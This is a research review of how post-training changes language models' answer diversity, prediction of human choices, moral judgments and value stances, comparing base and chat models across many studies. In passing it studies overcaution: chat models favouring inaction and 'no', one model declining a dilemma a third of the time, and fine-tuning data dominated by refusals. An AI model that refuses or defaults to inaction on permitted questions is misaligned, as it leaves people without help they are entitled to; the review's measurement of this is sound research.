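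The chat replies also overlapped more in wording than the base replies did. The researchers reduced each reply to its set of word stems and divided the number of stems two replies shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged 0.17 for pairs of base replies and 0.36 for pairs of chat replies. The chat replies were much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37, so a typical chat reply had room for several positions, while a typical base reply had room for barely one.

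Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each base reply's content a chat reply covered, and how helpful the base reply was. The base replies with the most uncovered content tended to be unhelpful, for example because they wandered off the question. This suggests that much of the lost variety was unhelpful content. However, the test covered only two sets of English questions and models of 7 billion parameters, and it relied on word overlap and on the judgment of GPT-4, which is itself a post-trained model.

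A "both" label is also not always desirable. Presenting both sides suits a question on which the evidence is divided, but a balanced discussion of whether dinosaurs were on the ark would be worse than a plain "no". Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance and suggest that a reply should state how much support each view has.

The base model could produce chat-like replies without further training. When Lake and colleagues put three example questions with good answers and some general instructions in the prompt, its helpfulness rose from 2.21 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, against 4.78 for the chat model, and its stances became more consistent. To match the chat model more closely, they then chose examples that resembled the question and added a summary of the chat model's own reply. The base model's replies were then nearly as similar to the chat model's as the chat model's were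 to each other (0.31 compared with 0.36 on the disputed questions, and 0.33 compared with 0.34 on 50 open-ended ones). Because the summary supplied much of the content, this similarity in wording overstates what the base model would do unaided. The experiment does show that the base model could already answer like an assistant, and that post-training made this its usual way of answering.

### Ten answers to a factual question

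*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a steeper fall. Liu tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, invite common misconceptions. Each model answered each question ten times, and a program grouped similar answers into clusters. The base model produced an average of 9.26 clusters per question, and the instruction-tuned model produced 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1 percent of questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the tuned one.

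These figures are weak evidence about opinions, because most TruthfulQA questions have a right answer. A user would want all ten replies to explain that swallowed watermelon seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and a base model that gives ten different replies is probably wrong in some of them. Questions about abortion or immigration have no comparable answer.

The clustering is also a problem because it can count two answers with the same meaning as different if their wording differs. The program grouped two answers together if at least 40 percent of the pairs of adjacent letters found in either answer appeared in both. When Liu regrouped the tuned model's answers by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 40 to 79 percent across all 790 questions. But Liu compared the base and tuned models only by letter pairs, so it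 is unknown how many of the base model's nine clusters were different claims and how many were different phrasings.

The gap also depends on the length of the answers. Liu's main experiments cut answers off at 40 tokens, about 27 words. On the first 50 questions, the tuned model produced 3.02 clusters at that limit, 7.46 at 100 tokens and 8.30 at 200, close to the base model's 9.26. Liu attributes part of this rise to the method of comparing letter pairs. Even at the longest setting, the tuned model gave a single cluster on 8 percent of questions, while the base model almost never did.

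Other model families narrowed much less when measured the same way. Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, produced 8.01 clusters, against 9.28 for its base. Tulu 3 produced 9.31, against 9.46 for the base Llama 3.1 8B, and that difference was not statistically significant. The drop from 9.26 to 3.58 comes from one model giving short factual answers, so it is a poor estimate of how post-training affects variety in general.

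### Predicting what people choose

Variety in a model's answers is worth keeping only if it resembles the way people's answers vary. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201, a dataset of written transcripts from behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The tasks include gambling, memory and deciding whether a string of letters is an English word. A model reads a transcript up to the point where the participant responds, and the researchers record the probability it assigns to that response.

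By this measure, the base models' average advantage was d = 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 over models trained to process images as well. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew with each generation:

| Generation | Average d |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Base models improved over the same period, so a growing gap does not by itself mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

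Even the largest of these effects is below 0.2, the usual threshold for a small one. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random score from the base model would be higher than one from the post-trained model about 53 percent of the time at a d of 0.11, and about 54.5 percent at a d of 0.16. The gap still appeared in every kind of experiment, and was largest in language and reasoning tasks. The researchers suggest that base models capture the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then removes them. Prompt format does not explain the gap. Post-trained models did even worse with their own chat templates, so the main results leave the templates out.

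Narrowing would produce some of this effect automatically, because concentrating probability on the same top choice can raise a model's loss without changing its accuracy. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each person's choice, so lower is better. Suppose that 70 percent of people choose gamble A and 30 percent choose gamble B. A model that gives A 70 percent has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives A 97 percent has a loss of 1.07, because it gives only 3 percent to the option that 30 percent of people choose. If they had to name one option, both models would name A and be right 70 percent of the time.

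Binz and colleagues ruled out sharpening as the only cause because post-trained models were less accurate on the experiments with a fixed set of options, across families, sizes and types of post-training. In the shuffling test on opinion polls, by contrast, narrowing could account for nearly all of the gap. The two tests use different tasks and measures, and both results can be correct. Most of the loss may come from overconfidence, and a smaller part from a real change in which answer the model prefers.

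### Differences between people, and one person's wavering

High entropy can come from a population of people who disagree or from one person who gives a different answer each time. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) used a measure that separates the two.

In one task, researchers asked models for the colour they most associate with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". They simulated 150 respondents, each of whom gave two colours per word, and compared the typical difference between one respondent's two colours with the typical difference between respondents. If the two differences are equal, the respondents are interchangeable and the variety is only noise. If the difference between respondents is larger, they have different associations. The measure is the gap between the two differences divided by √2, so if one person's choices differ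 by 10 units and different people's choices differ by 30, it is about 14. The human average was 15.82.

In the other task, respondents answered questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. A statistical model used the pattern of answers to estimate the probability that the respondents did not all have the same concept of a thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for common animals and, as one would expect, higher for American politicians, at 0.69.

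No model came close to human diversity on these tasks, even when the researchers raised the sampling temperature or gave each simulated respondent an age, home town and occupation. The models trained with preference optimization were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. Only one of the five comparisons, Llama 2 7B against its chat version, includes a base model. The other four compare a fine-tuned model with one that also went through preference optimization, so they give some evidence about the effect of that stage but little about how much diversity differs from that of a base model.

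Binz and colleagues found a similar weakness with real people's details. They put each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and other facts into the prompt as an interview, and this hardly changed how well any model, base or post-trained, predicted that person's responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02). A base model can therefore give a wide spread of answers even if describing a particular person in the prompt doesn't make it answer like that person.

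### Training that keeps the variety

Current training goals narrow the range of a model's answers, and researchers have begun to train for variety instead. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained base models on more than 40 data sources in which many answers are valid, including individual people's survey answers, poems in a set format and random draws from a known distribution. Each training example contains a short description followed by many outputs from one source, such as a series of answers by the same person. The model learns only from predicting the outputs. Because several outputs could validly come next, it predicts best when it gives each one a probability equal to its true frequency, and adjusts those probabilities as it sees more outputs from the same source.

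The researchers compared three versions of each model on data sources held out of training. In one test, the model reads several of one respondent's answers to the World Values Survey and predicts the next. The table gives the loss on the person's real answer and the accuracy of the model's top choice.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 / 42.1% | 4.10 / 40.4% | 1.36 / 42.6% |
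| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 / 41.1% | 4.35 / 40.6% | 1.48 / 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 / 41.6% | 1.76 / 39.4% | 1.42 / 41.7% |

Ordinary instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy by less than two points but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that Gemma gave to a person's real answer fell from about 22 percent to under 2 percent. Gemma chose almost as accurately as before but put far too much probability on its choices, which fits the explanation that most of the damage comes from overconfidence. The damage to Llama was much smaller, so the effect again varied by model family. Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in all three families.

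Spectrum tuning uses no chat-style data and is designed to fit distributions. It therefore shows that further training need not narrow a model's answers, but not that one model can be a good assistant and keep the base model's variety. The same goes for Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues included in their tests. Its developers fine-tuned it on an earlier, smaller collection of psychology experiments, and it predicted people's responses in new experiments better than the model it was built from, by an average d of 0.28. That is more than twice the average drop from instruction tuning.

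Skipping the usual stages can also preserve variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model kept a median of 94 percent of the base model's diversity across tasks. On creative writing it kept nearly all of that diversity but won only about half of its comparisons, probably because nothing in its training rewarded good writing.

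### When a narrow range of answers is a loss

There is a reasonable case that an assistant should answer consistently. Two people who ask the same question about a medicine should not get different advice because of a random draw. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) name customer support as a setting where developers need tight control of a model's behaviour. They also point out that a model which matches the spread of a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. Matching a population also does little for an individual user, who sees only one answer from the distribution and learns nothing about the others.

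Narrowing is a loss for researchers who use models as stand-ins for people. A simulated poll in which 99 percent of respondents agree is wrong even if it gets the majority view right. Narrowing also affects ordinary users in a less obvious way, because some methods for catching a model's errors work by asking it the same question several times and treating disagreement as a warning. Liu found that on 40 percent of the 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B fell into a single cluster. On those questions such methods did no better than chance, because the answers agreed whether they were right or wrong. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 on a smaller set of questions reduced the share with a single cluster only from 62 to 38 percent.

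These arguments mostly concern different uses of a model, and the disagreement gets smaller if a consistent default can give way when a user supplies a reason. Sorensen and colleagues call this steerable pluralism, the ability to take on a particular person's or group's perspective on request. *Spectrum Tuning* compared base and instruction-tuned models on 76 combinations of task and model family in which the model had to adapt to examples in the prompt. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of them and raised it in 7, even though the researchers tried three prompt formats for each tuned model and kept the best. On eight tests of general ability, which have one right answer, the tuned models used examples as well as the base models or better in nearly every case. The tuned models could still learn from a prompt, but they had become harder to move away from their own preferred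 answers. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning creates strong expectations that a few examples can't override. Even a user who wants an assistant to be consistent by default could count this as a loss, because it makes the assistant worse at following that user's own views.

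## Moral judgments before and after post-training

Researchers can use moral dilemmas to check whether a model responds to the content of a question, by asking about the same choice in two opposite ways and seeing whether the answers are consistent. Moral dilemmas also raise the question of whether post-training changes a model's ability to tell one kind of moral concern from another.

Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. In the United States, liberals give more weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the five more equally. Some psychologists argue that all moral judgment is based on perceived harm. Studies usually find several overlapping dimensions. Researchers measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire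 or with short vignettes that respondents rate from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one fairness vignette, a student copies a classmate's exam answers, and in a loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

Sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, set such concerns against the number of lives saved. In the footbridge version, saving five people requires pushing a man onto the tracks instead of diverting the trolley with a lever. *A moral Turing test* summarises earlier experiments in which people were less willing to push the man than to pull the lever. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI chat models on both cases, 1,000 times each. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and never advised pushing the man. o1-mini advised pulling the lever 99.2 percent of the time and pushing the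 man 40.1 percent of the time, and it declined to answer the footbridge question 33.1 percent of the time. Both models are post-trained, so any effect of post-training on answers to such dilemmas may depend heavily on how the model was post-trained.

### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with four chat models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In the first of four studies, 285 participants from a representative US sample and the four models answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. On the moral dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Psychologists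 call this preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action omission bias.

The models also preferred inaction in collective action problems. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, such as quitting a job, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it meant changing nothing.

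A tendency to answer "no" is easy to confuse with a preference for inaction. Suppose a roommate needs help while you are on an important call. If the question is "Do you leave the call?", "no" means staying on the call, so a model that tends to answer "no" will seem to prefer inaction. Researchers therefore also need to ask "Do you stay on the call?", where "no" means leaving.

A hypothetical model answers "no" 80 percent of the time when asked whether to leave the call, and "no" 60 percent of the time when asked whether to stay. It therefore chooses to leave in 20 percent of answers to the first question and 60 percent of answers to the second. The average, 40 percent, shows a mild preference for inaction. The 40-point difference is due to wording alone, and Cheung and colleagues call it a yes–no bias.

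The second study, with 474 new participants, used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The third used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models showed both biases in both studies. On average, people's answers to the Reddit cases differed by 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings, while the four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

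Only the fourth study examined post-training. It compared the pretrained Llama 3.1, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, the version fine-tuned on psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

Cheung and colleagues write in their abstract that the biases "likely arise" from chat fine-tuning, but elsewhere they refer more cautiously to "some evidence" for this. Maier told Dolan more firmly in an interview that efforts to align the model for chatbot use had "induced" the biases. He added that preference optimization alone is not enough to detect or avoid them.

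The cautious wording fits the design better because the comparison covers only one model family and cannot separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference optimization. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) notes that, for cognitive biases in general, it had been unclear whether differences between models came from pretraining, fine-tuning or random variation between training runs. Centaur does rule out the explanation that fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model produces the biases regardless of the training data.

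The pretrained model's lack of bias is harder to interpret, because base models often give answers close to an even split, and such answers would also pass both tests.

### What a pull toward "no" consists of

A model with a yes–no bias may favour the word "no", the option printed last, or a negative verdict on whatever the question proposes, and a pair of opposite questions cannot separate these causes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated them by varying each one independently. It tested ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, and collected 1.35 million answers.

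Huang asked models whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, putting each question once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" first. A second set of questions replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Each bias is scored from −1 to 1. A model that answered "no" to every yes–no question would score −1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias in the experiment, at −0.91. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and the printed order of the options accounted for the remaining −0.21. With neutral labels, its tendency to give one kind of verdict was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

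By contrast, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08, so it would pass the usual test with opposite questions. But it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when Huang balanced the words, labels and positions.

The direction of the bias therefore varies among chat models, although a bias toward "no" is common. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models favored "no" whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing, contrary to its hypothesis that they would agree too readily, as people do in surveys. In English, replacing neutral A/B answers with yes/no answers raised the number of "no"-equivalent responses by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

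A chat model can have consistent judgments despite these format effects. Huang also asked for graded ratings of each course of action, in many equivalent forms, and the ratings agreed fairly well with each other. In a further test, the models stated their decisions in free text and a separate model classified them. The classified decisions matched the ratings closely (median correlation 0.87). A single yes-or-no question per dilemma is therefore a poor way to measure a shift.

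### Agreement with people's verdicts

Early work on whether human feedback brings models closer to people's moral judgments had mixed results. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 62 moral stories from four cognitive science papers and asked 25 people whether each protagonist's act was permissible. The stories vary details that affect people's judgments, such as whether the harm was avoidable and whether the protagonist used personal force. The researchers labeled each story "yes", "no" or, if 40 to 60 percent of people said yes, "ambiguous". They sorted each model's answers by the same rule and counted how often the model's label matched the people's.

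Nie and colleagues state in their introduction that RLHF leads to better agreement with people, but their results for moral stories are a clear exception. OpenAI's davinci-v2, which had supervised fine-tuning, matched people on 32.3 percent of these stories, while davinci-v3, which had RLHF, matched them on 20.2 percent. On a separate set of stories about what caused an event, agreement rose slightly from v2 to v3, from 37.8 to 41.3 percent. Nie and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that RLHF seems to have lowered agreement on moral judgment.

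Overconfidence explains much of this drop, because a model that becomes nearly certain about every story can't match people on the ambiguous ones. People disagreed on 29 of the 62 stories, so a model that always gave "yes" a probability of 50 percent would have matched them on 47 percent of the stories. That is more than any model in the study, including the best, GPT-4, which reached 41.9 percent.

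Another measure uses only the 33 stories on which people mostly agreed. It gives the chance that a model assigns a higher probability of "yes" to a story people found permissible than to one they did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. After RLHF, this measure fell only from 0.67 to 0.61, while the average error in the model's probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.51. RLHF seems to have changed how sure the model was much more than which acts it condemned.

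Neither davinci model is a base model, and later RLHF models did better. GPT-3.5-turbo matched people on 40.3 percent of the moral stories, and Anthropic's first Claude matched them on 37.1 percent. But *MoCa* had to ask chat models for a label directly instead of reading probabilities, and it warns against comparing the two kinds of model. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, as evidence that RLHF did not have the same effect on moral judgment even across the first models trained with it.

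### Vignettes, driverless cars and whistleblowers

Most studies of models' moral judgments compare post-trained models with people and don't measure the models' judgments before post-training. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. Larger and more capable models differed more from the human ratings.

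This resembles the American liberal profile, and post-training is a plausible cause. Kirgis found that models from the same company resemble each other, which is consistent with that explanation, but companies also differ in their pretraining data. Kirgis states that the study's design cannot show where in training the differences arise. Kirgis suggests that loyalty ratings are low because developers train directly for honesty, which often conflicts with loyalty. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version could test this.

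The Moral Machine experiment asks whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot avoid hitting someone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) measures nine preferences, including sparing more people, sparing people who obey the law, and staying on course instead of swerving. It compares versions and sizes of models within families such as GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemma, both with each other and with human preferences. Like Kirgis's comparison, this one doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

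The format problem affects these results too. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted those studies' results. It concludes that the earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld. For everyday verdicts, the Reddit cases used by Cheung and colleagues are more informative because each is worded in two opposite ways, but that study also compares finished chat models with people.

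*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative: whether reporting it is right, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. It also compares two kinds of post-training, tuning to follow instructions and tuning for reasoning, in OLMo models of two sizes. The gap between what a model called right and what it expected people to do varied with both the kind of tuning and the model's size. In some settings, the model's estimate of how often people report fell. The paper suggests only that post-training may contribute to a bias toward prescriptive answers. Without base models, the study can't show whether either kind of tuning created the gap.

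### Moral foundations inside the models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven matched pairs of models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mistral 7B. They examined the models' activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text.

They collected about 200 short vignettes for each of the five foundations, most of them written by a language model and checked by people, plus a control set about breaches of ordinary social convention. To find the "care" direction, for example, they averaged a model's activations over the care vignettes and subtracted the average over the contrasting vignettes. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along the matching direction. If moral posts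 lie further along it than the social-norm baseline, the model's activations carry information about that foundation. They divided the distance between the two sets of scores by the typical spread within a set and reported the result for the layer where it was largest.

All 35 combinations of base model and foundation showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was encoded most strongly (median 0.39) and loyalty most weakly (0.24). Since no base model had been trained as an assistant, Yu and colleagues conclude that the distinctions emerge from predicting text.

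The separation is real but modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random moral post would score higher than a random baseline text about 69 percent of the time at a distance of 0.71, and about 55 percent of the time at 0.16. Chance is 50 percent. Choosing the best of a model's dozens of layers also makes finding some separation more likely.

Post-training changed these distances, in different directions in different families:

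| Pair | Change in separation after post-training |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | care rises by 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B | sanctity rises by 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no foundation changes by more than 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all five fall, by 0.09 to 0.34 |
| Larger Qwen2.5 models, Qwen3-30B-A3B | milder changes, mostly falls |

The decreases are less certain than the increases. The researchers measured both models at the layer where the base model's separation was largest, so that the result would not depend on the peak moving between layers. But the base model's score at that layer is partly due to chance, so the post-trained model will tend to score lower there even if its overall separation is unchanged. Llama's and Mistral's scores rose despite this bias.

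Another measure is the share of layers where the direction is reversed, so that moral text scores below the social-norm baseline. Post-training lowered this share from 33 to 4 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25 to 3 percent in the 70B model, but changed it little in the other families. Llama's existing distinction between moral and social-norm text thus became far more consistent across layers.

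The Reddit labels mark which moral foundation a post is about, so a model can separate posts about disobedience from posts about cheating whether or not it judges disobedience to be wrong. Two models that separate the posts identically could still give opposite verdicts on every vignette.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal direction for a moral foundation affects its answers. They used steering, adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it answered the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings rose and fell roughly in proportion to the multiple. This shows that artificially amplifying the directions can change what a model endorses on a questionnaire, but not that the directions determine its ordinary verdicts.

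Post-training changed the strength of this connection a good deal, but in different directions for different models. In the four Qwen pairs, the base model's ratings were about two to four times as responsive to steering as the post-trained model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, the post-trained model was about three and a half times as responsive as the base, and in Mistral 7B about 20 times. The Mistral gap may have less to do with morality than with the base model's difficulty answering questionnaires. Its slope was close to zero, and the base Mistral 7B that Serapio-García and colleagues tested barely responded consistently to any questionnaire. This can't explain the Qwen results, because there the base models responded more.

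### How much firmness alone could explain

Huang's method includes a formula that helps to connect these results. It treats the probability of choosing a course of action as

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's underlying preference is θ, the push from the wording is m (added for one wording and subtracted for the other), and s measures how gradually the answer changes as the preference changes. A small s means a firm model that answers almost all one way or the other. The invented examples below keep the push from the wording fixed at 0.2.

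| Invented model | θ | s | First wording | Opposite wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, no preference | 0 | 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Firm, no preference | 0 | 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 76 points |
| Hesitant, clear preference | 0.8 | 1 | 73% | 65% | 9 points |
| Firm, clear preference | 0.8 | 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% | under 1 point |

The wording has the same influence in every row, but the measured bias ranges from almost zero to 76 points. Post-training makes many models firmer, so it could produce a large yes–no bias on close dilemmas without making a model more sensitive to wording. It would also hide that sensitivity on dilemmas where the model has a clear preference.

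The same applies to inaction. A hesitant model with a slight preference for inaction (θ of −0.1 and s of 1, with no push from the wording) would choose to act 48 percent of the time, which looks like indifference. With s at 0.1, the same preference gives 27 percent. The chat version of Llama 3.1 may therefore have acquired its omission bias from fine-tuning, as Maier says, or fine-tuning may have exposed a preference already in the pretrained model but too weak to detect. Huang applied the method only to post-trained models. Using it with the same questions on a pretrained model and its post-trained version would distinguish the two explanations, because the method estimates preference and firmness separately.

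For now, the evidence is strongest that post-training changes how firmly a model answers and how it responds to the format of a moral question. The evidence for a stronger preference for inaction comes from one model family, and the size of that change is uncertain for the reason just given. The ability to tell the moral foundations apart changes least, in the sense that every base model already had it to some degree, though post-training strengthened or weakened it. The least studied question is whether post-training changes which acts a model considers wrong, because the clearest differences from human judgment, such as the low ratings for loyalty, come from models whose base versions were not tested.

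## Which part of training produces the shifts

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows only the combined effect of post-training. Researchers test copies of a model saved at different points in training to find out which stage changed its answers. They study how much depends on the base model by giving different base models the same training data, or by changing the text that a base model learns from. Most of these experiments don't measure personality traits.

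### Stances during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, post-trained four base models themselves: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They tested each copy saved during training on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate change, the death penalty and religion. They selected the questions from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, keeping only those whose answers depend on values, such as whether a country should stop immigration.

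The models answered in their own words, which avoids the problems with lettered options. Each model wrote five replies to every question, and GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or took no side. The averages of these probabilities are the tested model's stance on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 replies by hand and reported 92 percent agreement with GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93 percent of 25,000 replies.

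For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers compared two widely used datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Fine-tuning on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share neared its peak within the first 9 percent of training steps. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral replies by one point and of supportive replies by 15.

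These differences match the training data. Among the examples that touched on the 11 topics, 72 percent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. The neutral examples in WildChat were mostly refusals (62 percent of a sample of 500), so the model learned from them largely to decline and only partly to set out both sides. Nobody designed either dataset to teach political views. The stances came from earlier OpenAI assistants, and fine-tuning passed them on to a new model.

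The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models further with three methods of preference optimization. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. DPO also refers back to the starting model. SimPO does not, but its training signal fades once the preferred answer is ahead of the rejected one by a set margin. Each cell in the table gives the change, in percentage points, in the probability of a supportive, neutral and opposing reply after training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs.

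| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +5 / −5 / +1 | +11 / −10 / 0 | +20 / −18 / −1 |
| DPO | +7 / −13 / +6 | +2 / −12 / +10 | +1 / −10 / +10 |
| SimPO | +11 / −10 / 0 | +18 / −17 / −1 | +27 / −24 / −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call this "minimal to no value drift". That description fits the abortion results but understates the shift on climate change, where SimPO raised support by 27 points, more than Alpaca raised it on immigration. Neutral replies also became rarer in all nine cells. It is safer to conclude that preference optimization on ordinary data changes stances less than supervised fine-tuning does.

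The researchers attribute the small changes to the data. They measured the stances in UltraFeedback and a second dataset, HH-RLHF, and found that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs took nearly the same position and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs provides little signal for changing the model's position.

### Preference pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a wide gap in values between the paired answers. For each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, they had a chat model write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it. They trained each model once with the supportive answers as the preferred ones and once with the opposing answers. The table gives the average change in the probability of the preferred stance over the 11 topics, calculated from their figures for each topic.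 Both models had been fine-tuned on WildChat.

| Model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | Support | 0.00 | +0.42 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | Oppose | +0.05 | +0.49 | +0.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | Support | −0.02 | +0.44 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3 4B | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.23 | 0.00 |

Preference optimization with DPO can clearly override the stances that fine-tuning produced. On abortion, it made Llama's replies 84 points more supportive or 90 points more opposed, depending only on which answers the researchers marked as preferred. They describe DPO as strengthening a stance the model already leans toward and moving it only partway toward the opposite one. That description fits Qwen's averages but not Llama's.

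PPO hardly changed either model's stances, which the paper attributes to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. Weakening the penalty moved the stances further. But in models first trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition by an average of 36 points when opposing answers were preferred, compared with 27 for DPO. This result needs checking, because the paper lists changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B that are identical to the second decimal, and one set is probably a copying error.

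How far a training stage shifts a model depends on the data, the algorithm and the result of the previous stage. The finding that supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect comes from common training recipes, and a developer who wrote preference pairs about warmth or caution could get a different result.

### Swapping fine-tuning data between base models

Itzhak and colleagues used what they call cross-tuning to separate the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned two models with published instruction data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own dataset and, separately, on the other's. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between a user and an assistant, and T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and some of the starting values.

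The scores cover 32 cognitive biases, not personality traits. Each score compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test anchoring, for example, one version asks what share of a budget the model would allocate, and the other first asks whether it would allocate more than 74 percent. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is zero if the extra sentence makes no difference.

The two base models had almost no bias on the items that led the researchers to choose them. On a test of whether a believable conclusion affects judgments of valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. Their developers' fine-tuning then moved OLMo to −0.32 and T5 to 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo-based models still had negative scores for this bias, and most T5-based models still had positive ones.

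To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. Models with different bases were about 12 percent further apart on average than models with the same base, while models with different fine-tuning data were about 4 percent further apart than models with the same data. The silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and reaches 1 for tight, well-separated ones, was 0.10 for models grouped by base and 0.03 for models grouped by data. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on shared datasets showed the same pattern.

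The base model thus mattered more than the data, but neither explains most of the differences, since groups with a silhouette score of 0.10 overlap heavily. Chance also played a part, since some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on their original data and averaged over seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the developers' own versions.

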